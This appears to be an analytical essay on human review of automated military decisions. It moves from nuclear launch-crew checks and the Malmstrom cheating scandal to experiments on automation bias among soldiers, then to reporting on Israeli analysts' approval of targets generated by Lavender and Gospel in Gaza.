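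The Air Force took Hering out of the class. It said he had no "need to know" how he could tell whether an order was lawful. A board of inquiry recommended discharging Hering, who had been expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel. After two years of appeals, he left the service and became a long-haul truck driver. Rosenbaum dedicated a book to Hering, so he is not a neutral source, and his article gives the Air Force's case only briefly.

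That case deserves more attention than Rosenbaum gives it. Most missile officers are in their twenties, and nobody elected them. If each could decide which presidential orders to obey, they would be making a decision that belongs to an elected leader, and enemies might doubt that the United States would retaliate. But Hering wanted a way to tell whether an order was lawful, not a veto. He told the board that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary at the time, reportedly had a similar worry about Nixon and sent word that anyone who received "unusual orders" from the president should check with him first. If so, that safeguard depended on who was defence secretary.

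Hering lost his career for asking a question, so in his case the arrangement failed the test of independence. Some evidence suggests that the Air Force also screened out doubters in less dramatic ways. Steve Jonak, a former trainee, told the student newspaper The Kirkwood Call (*They Did What*, 2011) that he had to sign a form promising "to the best of my knowledge" to launch on a valid presidential order, and that anyone who refused had to find another career. At the end of the course the trainees had to sign again, without the qualifying phrase, and Jonak, who was first in his class, hesitated. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the requirement for a positive attitude.

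Selecting for reliability probably lowers *q*, because it removes people who are unstable, in debt or open to blackmail. It may also raise ρ if it leaves crews who think alike and have learned not to voice doubts. The manual does not list asking questions as a fault, and an official could reasonably treat Hering's question as a sign of the integrity and judgment the manual requires. But an official who lost confidence in him would have to remove him, and the review would take place within the department.

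### Cheating at Malmstrom

Selection did not guarantee integrity either. In 2013 Air Force investigators looking into drug use found test answers on the phones of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In January 2014 the Air Force implicated 34 officers in cheating, and all of them lost their certification, as Garamone reported in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*. By late March the number of officers implicated had reached 100.

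Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear bomber and missile forces, gave the results at the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The cheating began as early as November 2011 and lasted until November 2013. Investigators reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79, involving about two in five of the base's roughly 200 missile officers. Some had sent, received or asked for answers, and others had known but said nothing. Investigators called the four officers at the centre of the cheating "the librarians", according to PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014).

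Wilson said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%. But commanders sometimes decided promotions on scores alone, so officers felt they had to get 100%. They also believed that any mistake could end their careers, which discouraged them from admitting weaknesses and working on them.

In the investigation's survey, 60.2% of respondents agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, and another 10.4% declined to answer. One crew member called the leaders "just another generation of cheaters", according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. The investigators also found evidence that instructors at Vandenberg had "conditioned" students to expect help on tests at their first base. None of the 15 trainees in a focus group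 at Vandenberg wanted to be a missile officer.

The cheating happened in a programme that obliges people to report one another, but it was drug investigators from outside the missile force who found it. "If one person had spoken up, this could have been very different," said Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force. If the base had paired its 200 officers at random, both members would have been involved in about 15% of crews, and neither would have had much incentive to report the other. Sharing test answers is very different from launching a missile, so the Malmstrom case can't be used to estimate *q* for a launch. But it does show that colleagues who are supposed to check one another can all fail for the same reason.

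Nine leaders at the base lost their posts and the wing commander resigned, but the Air Force punished nobody higher up for the cheating. Wilson said that the evidence did not lead to other bases, but reporters at the briefing were sceptical. Investigators had interviewed crews at those bases without searching their phones.

In his thesis, *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, Fujii-Takamoto (2016), a serving officer, blames nearly 25 years of neglect after the Cold War more than the individuals. He cites an earlier failure in 2007, when personnel in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear warheads onto a bomber that then flew to Louisiana. The Air Force lost track of the warheads for 36 hours, even though many people were responsible for accounting for them.

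### What AI targeting staffs could borrow

Several nuclear practices would suit staff who review targets proposed by AI. The most useful may be requiring that the second person be able to recognise a mistake. A targeting cell could also avoid pairing two newcomers, treat an unreviewed approval as a violation even if no harm followed, and let a separate team block a strike. Continuous evaluation could catch an analyst who is exhausted or compromised, though it should not penalise one who often disagrees with the software.

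The check itself is harder to copy. A launch crew compares an order with secret material, and the order either passes or fails. An analyst has to judge whether a blurred shape is a launcher, and will sometimes be wrong. Adding a second independent analyst squares the probability of a wrong approval, which helps much less when that probability is large. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and an analyst approves a wrong one 30% of the time. One analyst would let 30 errors through, and two independent analysts would let through 9. But if both tend to trust the same software label, so that the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, about 20 would get through.

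Careful review also takes more staff when there are many targets. If two people each spend ten minutes on every target, 1,000 targets a day take 333 hours of work, or 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts. With a smaller staff, each review has to be shorter. A 30-minute delay is impractical if the target is a truck that may drive away. Nuclear crews can take elaborate precautions because they almost never have to act.

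### AI and the order to launch

Congress first wrote a policy on AI and nuclear launch into law in December 2024, as section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, US policy is that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how crews validate communications from their commanders. Carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must still require "positive human actions". The section is titled a "sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for opinions rather than commands, so it is weaker than a ban with penalties.

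Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy still allows AI to support early warning and strategic communications. If an AI system wrongly detected incoming missiles, and the president believed it and ordered a launch, the two officers who authenticated the order and turned their keys would have no way to question the warning, even though people would have taken every required action.

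The United States, Britain and France have made a broader commitment to keep human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as quoted in *Nuclear command and control* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The word "informing" could extend the commitment beyond the launch to the early-warning system, though the commitment does not define human control. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, also agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

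## An experiment on how far West Point cadets trust AI advice

A second analyst in a targeting cell helps only if that analyst can notice when the software is wrong. Until recently, hardly anyone had measured how often soldiers do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young members of the public did.

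The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets to invite them to take the survey, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course grade, and 236 completed it. The members of the public had done the same exercise in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

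### One trial and its four outcomes

Each participant decided whether aircraft in still pictures belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They went by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with ten or seven seconds to answer. They could see enough of the aircraft in the easier rounds to check it against a guide, but one of the three features was completely hidden in the hardest rounds.

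Suppose a cadet identifies an aircraft as friendly. She then reads that a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, has identified it as an enemy. She also reads either that this adviser has had "extensive testing and training" for the task or that the adviser is still in testing. She sees her first answer again and either confirms or changes it. In a few control rounds, she gets no advice and no chance to change her answer.

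If the aircraft is friendly, she is right to keep her answer, and switching shows automation bias. If it is an enemy, she is right to switch, and the researchers count keeping her answer as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time, even when it came from an adviser with extensive testing.

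### What the cadets did

Across all rounds with advice, whether from AI or a human, cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the public 23%. When Kahn and colleagues compare the different kinds of advice, they report averages of only 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, and do not explain why these are lower. On either measure, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.

The cadets treated AI and human advisers almost alike, but they trusted advisers more when told they were well tested. On the lower measure, they switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. It usually makes sense to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the well-tested advisers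 were wrong just as often as the others. The cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on accuracy, so a department that exaggerated its test results could probably mislead them too.

Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. To count mistakes, the researchers looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the answer themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
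|---|---|---|
| Switched, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched, averages used to compare kinds of advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of 516 cadet and 1,592 public trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the same 516 and 1,592 trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

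The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate over-trust. The 516 cadet trials seem to include every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong, because 236 cadets doing five such rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures are the better estimates because they come from a regression that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and practice scores. The cadets' advantage is statistically significant, but it is based on only 20 cadet errors.

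The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked only at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But the advice was random and there were two possible answers, so that would leave about half as many trials as they report. The count therefore probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so this could account for most of their supposed aversion. The researchers concede that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own answers. They had predicted that cadets would be less averse than the public but found no evidence for it.

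Aversion can kill people, and Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, accepted output that was wrong.

### A little knowledge of AI

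The 2022 survey suggests some caution about staffing a targeting cell with people who already know something about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, scored all 9,000 participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Participants with the lowest scores switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

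These rates include switches that corrected a mistake. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more AI background made better use of AI advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, few people scored near the top of the AI background scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 people got both knowledge questions completely right.

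The curve comes from a logistic regression. If *p* is the probability that someone switches after AI advice and *b* is their AI background from 0 to 1, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + 1.289\,b - 1.547\,b^2$$

where *a* covers everything else about the person and the round. The squared term matters more as *b* grows, so the probability rises at first and then falls. It peaks where *b* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42.

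The West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale. That is almost exactly at the peak, where people should be easiest to sway, yet the cadets switched less than the public. Kahn and colleagues place them past the peak, where trust is better calibrated. The raw averages from 2022 fit that reading better, because they peaked at a score of about 0.2, below the cadets' average. But in the researchers' own regression, AI background made no detectable difference to whether someone followed wrong advice. That regression has no squared term, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall. Even so, something other than familiarity with AI seems to explain why the cadets switched less.

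### What could explain the cadets' results

The researchers suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. All cadets learn some military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them to work with AI. But cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, and the academy may choose careful students. The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the regression on errors does not adjust for country.

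Skill at the task may matter more than attitudes to machines. The public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Someone who cannot tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one has good reason to take advice, whatever its source. A difference remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

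The three-year gap between the surveys also makes them harder to compare, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still works because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and because the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first argument is sound for identifying aircraft, but people's willingness to trust an AI's advice could have changed a good deal. The researchers also accept that some of the cadets' greater AI background comes from exposure to new tools since 2022. It is unclear whether young civilians in 2025 would have been more trusting or more suspicious.

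The academy could run a better test fairly cheaply. It could give a randomly chosen half of a class its AI training a term earlier than the other half, and test everyone in between.

### From still pictures to a targeting cell

Even if training did produce the cadets' advantage, a targeting cell works under different conditions. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst who reviews a machine's list sees the machine's answer first and may never form her own. The error rates also cover only rounds in which the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide. The researchers left out the harder rounds because participants sometimes had no way to verify the answer, but identifying a covered truck beside a farm building is more like those harder rounds.

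The advice in the experiment was also wrong half the time, and real targeting software that inaccurate would not stay in use for long. More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how a tired analyst behaves after hundreds of correct recommendations.

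The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software did not flag it. For example, an analyst may correctly assess every suspected launcher on a list but overlook a school next to one of them.

### Experiments with other soldiers

Australian researchers found even less deference to AI in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues). Eighty-one trainee officers watched video clips through the sights of a simulated remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a stranger. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

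The trainees made mistakes that correct labels could have prevented. In one series of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. But Dobos and colleagues had told them that the labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see the object for themselves. Such a warning may prevent over-trust but also make the software useless.

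An Israeli study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, is closer to real targeting. They built a replica of a real military decision support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

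This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines. But people who approve strikes less readily don't necessarily make fewer mistakes, and extra detail could persuade them to approve a bad target as well as a good one. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations. The participants also knew that nobody would die whatever they answered.

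There is less evidence about senior officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed it, and those who favoured congressional approval for AI tended to trust it more. The survey did not test whether the officers would notice AI errors.

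### Selecting and training for competence

Since AI background predicts so little, armed forces would do better to test candidates than to count their AI courses. A candidate could review a few hundred old images, each with right or wrong advice from the software. The examiners would record whether her own first answer was right, how often wrong advice changed a right answer, and how often right advice corrected a wrong one. They would need all three measures because a candidate who ignored the software would show no automation bias even though she also missed its correct advice.

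Training could use the same material, with new images after each software update. The cadets' response to the descriptions of testing suggests that analysts would also use information about a system's record if they had it. That information should be specific, such as how often the software mistakes a grain truck for a launcher in winter, rather than a general statement that the system was "extensively tested."

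The West Point experiment did not measure independence from superiors, because the advisers were supposed to be teammates with no stated authority over the cadets, and a cadet who rejected their advice risked nothing. In a targeting cell, the person checking the software's answer may have to report to the colonel who writes her appraisal. Researchers could study this pressure by having participants record a private judgment and then report to a senior officer who has already endorsed the software's answer. If many participants who privately spotted an error still approved the target, better training in spotting errors would do little to stop the strike.

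## Analysts who approved AI-generated targets in Gaza

In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers checked targets suggested by software while their superiors demanded more targets. On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, had attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the most intense bombing campaigns of this century. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to help find people and buildings to bomb, but maintains that humans identified every target. Some of the people involved have since told journalists what they did, nearly all of them anonymously.

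### What the software produced

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. The IDF (2024) says it combines many data sets and points analysts to objects that may be linked to an armed group. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, it uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks. An analyst vetted each suggestion, and a senior officer added those that passed to the "target bank", a store of targets ready to strike. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once found 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day.

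Lavender, which identifies people as possible targets, became public through +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers. They said that the software learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise the score. Everyone above a chosen threshold became a possible target, and the list peaked at 37,000 names. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a listed man entered his family home, where the army found it easiest to locate him.

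People chose the training data, set the threshold, checked the names, estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, and approved the strike. The officers who spoke about quick approvals were mostly describing the check on names.

### The 20-second check

In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each of them. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names Lavender had produced by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them.

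An officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone still had to estimate civilian harm before a strike. By his account, the check for a male voice could not catch the most common mistake, which was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

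The reported error rate of 10% may be too low for the longest lists. A sample of 300 names would have measured the rate to within about three percentage points, but only for the threshold in use that day. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, which adds people whom the software rated as less certain. For example, if 10% of an original 20,000 names were wrong, and 30% of another 17,000 added under a lower threshold, the full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19%.

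The size of the list also raises doubts. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six officers, gives prewar estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, the list held 33,300 militants. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference. Otherwise, the list was less accurate than the sample suggested, or the army used a wider definition of a militant. B. recalled that the definition was at times so broad that the machine flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

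Nobody outside the IDF knows how many of these people the air force bombed after such a check. One officer, E., remembered that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war.

### How many civilians a strike could kill

Two of the officers said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, traced the higher figure to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike on a wide range of targets, including the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts, officers could sometimes risk five civilian deaths and rarely ten or more.

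A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. The high command removed that limit two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when they attacked low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

An officer can respect such a limit only if he knows roughly how many people are in the building. Early in the war, many officers used a crude estimate:

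$$\hat{N} = R \times p$$

Here *R* is the number of people who lived in the building before the war, and *p* is the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seem to have stayed, judging mainly by phone signals. In November 2023 the air force hit a house on the edge of Gaza City while attacking what the IDF said was a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood had stayed, the formula would give four people. According to two surviving brothers, 52 were inside because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 died. A careful reviewer using that formula would still have approved the strike, because an estimate of four was well within the limit.

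### What the IDF denies

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it used no AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF says that an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. It says its procedures forbid relying on either tool alone.

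The IDF's denial that it uses AI to make predictions about people is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The IDF was also more willing to talk about automation before +972 Magazine revealed Lavender in April 2024. In December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* reported the IDF's claim that AI was selecting many targets in real time.

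The rest of the denial is harder to test because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF and the officers disagree about how much checking followed.

### Hurried analysts or permissive commanders

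At least eight officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that the amount of checking varied by unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, Lavender's listing was enough. The IDF replied that relying on Lavender's listing alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

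The Post likewise found that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One person familiar with the work said that at times soldiers had to confirm only that the target was male. The same person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said soldiers "sometimes cut all the work".

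Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, write in a footnote that the reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite only the Post investigation, which shows that 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere. The investigation does not refute B.'s account, since it also describes strikes with no corroboration.

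They are probably right about the commanders, however. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If they had divided the 37,000 names among themselves, worked eight-hour shifts and spent ten minutes on each name, they would have finished in under three days. A real check would have taken longer, because they had other work, including Gospel's targets, and because phones change hands. But a shortage of time can't fully explain a 20-second check. Commanders had decided that a 10% error rate was good enough for junior militants, and B. did what that decision required. This would also fit the experiment with a replica targeting system in which Israeli personnel showed no automation bias, because an analyst can follow an order to accept the list without trusting the system.

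None of these witnesses could see the whole process. The six officers knew their own units and shifts, and most could only infer why the rules had changed. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and verified the orders with officers who knew their content, so their evidence on the limits is the strongest. The Post's sources included former senior commanders who knew Unit 8200 well before the war, and some of them had opposed its leadership. The IDF should have records of who approved each target and when, but its public statements contain no figures on how long analysts took or how many names they rejected.

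### Who the reviewers were

The army drafted B. and D., two of the six, immediately after 7 October. B., whom +972 Magazine describes as a senior officer, joined a target operations room. Their call-up suggests they were reservists, though the published accounts include little about how long anyone had served. Reservists would have had little practice with Lavender's lists, which the army had used only as an auxiliary tool before 7 October. A soldier told the Post that some troops in the Gaza division were poorly trained in the technology and attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

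The most experienced people tended to work on other targets. Several elite intelligence units had time to look for small numbers of senior commanders, while units in the infantry divisions had to quickly locate tens of thousands of low-ranking militants. The units' own commanders therefore gave the least time to the list of low-ranking militants, where mistakes were most likely.

Unit 8200 had also changed its staff before the war. Yossi Sariel, who commanded it from 2021, had written a book under a pen name in which he called humans a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The Post reports that under him and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI. By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. An audit found that one of its language tools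 was less accurate than a human officer. Analysts who knew Arabic slang could have caught the tool's errors, so the reorganisation left the unit less able to check its software.

B. himself defended Lavender. He said that everyone in the room had lost someone on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grieving analysts might have made more mistakes without the software. But it supports using Lavender to check the decisions of angry people, whereas the army used the system to give them more targets.

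### Quotas and the cost of objecting

The pressure came from the top of the Israeli government. In an opinion essay for +972, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told the army did not have that many approved targets, he answered, "I don't care about targets."

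Five officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. "They really shouted at us," B. said. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought it was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make alone.

In Feaver's terms, an analyst who slowed down to check targets was shirking, since the elected prime minister wanted more strikes. Civilian control worked in the sense that the army did what its civilian leader demanded, but it did not protect an analyst who wanted to do less.

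Such an analyst could reject a name, but that achieved little. Another of the six said that if an attack did not go ahead, officers moved on, because "you have another 36,000 waiting". The analyst could also complain to a superior. In November and December 2023, air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. Senior American special operations officers had no more success when they warned that the model for estimating civilians was inaccurate.

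Unit 8200 once let junior analysts bypass their bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". Before 7 October, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans to break through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

Israeli soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, a rule that dates from a massacre trial in the 1950s. The rule is of limited use to an analyst checking names, because no single approval looks manifestly unlawful, even if all the approved strikes together would. The analyst sees one man on a list, military lawyers have accepted the targeting rules, and another officer will estimate the civilian deaths.

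### Lawyers, courts and the Knesset

Five people told the Post that before the war, a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target before it entered the target bank. After 7 October, the lawyers seem to have approved more targets by category. One of the six officers, A., said that the army's international law department had never given such "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths. The IDF says that its officers assess every strike individually. If A. is right, the lawyers had settled the most important question, how many civilians a strike could kill, before the analyst saw a name.

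These lawyers belong to a corps under the Military Advocate General, who also decides whether to open criminal investigations of soldiers. The office may therefore have to investigate strikes its own lawyers advised on. The defence minister appoints the Military Advocate General on the chief of staff's recommendation, but the office follows the attorney general, a civilian, on legal questions.

Few cases have led to punishment. In December 2024 the IDF said that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes. By then the IDF had dismissed two officers over a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and prosecutors had charged no one over the air campaign. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, the Turkish state broadcaster's summary of Ben Daniel's essay, puts the number of cases examined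 by August 2026 at about 150, out of tens of thousands of attacks, with no senior officer on trial. TRT Haber and the essay's publisher are both fiercely critical of the campaign, and the figure needs confirmation from the IDF. If there were 30,000 attacks, investigators examined about one in 200.

Investigators also have little evidence. Eleven officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that reviews after a strike rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. When the army killed someone the algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist, according to TRT Haber's summary. If so, the records would never show that a label was wrong, and nobody could check the 90% figure against results.

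Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs strong and convincing information about a person before a targeted killing, and that an independent investigation must follow. A check for a male voice would be hard to defend under that ruling. But anyone who brought a case would need to know how officers had approved a particular strike, and those records are secret.

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, supervises the military through its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, mostly in closed sessions. Members may have questioned officers about Lavender without the public learning of it. Aida Touma-Sliman, an Arab member of the Knesset, discussed the +972 investigation publicly, according to a 2024 commentary in the AI Incident Database.

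### The 2026 film and the hunt for its sources

In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's acronym for expected civilian deaths, at the Venice film festival. ETV Bharat's *Oscar-Winning Israeli Filmmakers' Documentary On Gaza War Premieres At Venice Film Festival* (2026) reports that 24 military and intelligence insiders speak in the film, including people who designed and operated the systems. The film builds on the earlier reporting, so it is only partly independent evidence. One interviewee claims Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers. Abraham says several sources support each key claim.

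The filmmakers disguised the faces and voices of all 24. Others refused to take part because they feared government reprisals, according to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). They had reason to fear them, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "blood libel", and The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* reported that military lawyers were considering legal action over the film and its sources. Netanyahu wanted the 24 held accountable and called their version of events false and misleading, according to UA.News' *NAZA premieres in Venice with Israeli military testimony*. He also announced a bill that could strip citizenship from people who "defame" soldiers.

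A government has a legitimate interest in protecting intelligence methods, and a secret channel to the Knesset would protect them better than a film would. But most of what voters know about how analysts checked the names Lavender generated comes from people who may have broken the law by describing those checks.

### Whether approval lends false legitimacy

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) that systems like Lavender give an illusion of legitimacy. She says the law of war requires someone to judge, from the circumstances, whether a person is a lawful target. In her view, an operator who approves a software-generated profile can't make that judgment, because the software has already picked out the features it treats as relevant and removed the context that gave them meaning. But the public, she argues, sees a human approval and assumes that someone has made the legal judgment.

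Ben Daniel adds that officers can approve each strike on its merits while the total becomes enormous, because the law applies to each attack separately. He calls the result genocide, an accusation that Israel rejects, but his point about totals does not depend on that word. The 500-a-day limit, the only known rule that addressed the total, lasted two days.

Some Israeli units recovered the context that Villar thinks the software removes. They started from the same databases and then listened until they heard a man talk about his role in Hamas. Her argument is too sweeping in this respect. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, give a better explanation by blaming the incentives and institutions around the software, which can make a reviewer's veto purely formal even when the technology would allow a real one.

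The IDF answers that an analyst's approval was never meant to be so decisive. A commander decides on the strike, considers the law and civilian harm, and remains responsible. Legally, that commander is judged on the information available before the strike, so a tragic result doesn't prove a crime. This correctly describes who is responsible, and it fits the evidence that commanders' rules mattered more than how fast any analyst worked.

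Senior commanders depended on intelligence reports, which former officials told the Post did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who read "confirmed militant" could not tell whether someone had overheard a confession or spent 20 seconds checking a voice. If higher command had also fixed the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance, the commander had less reason to weigh the individual case. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that no one can set a number for a whole category of targets and call every strike lawful.

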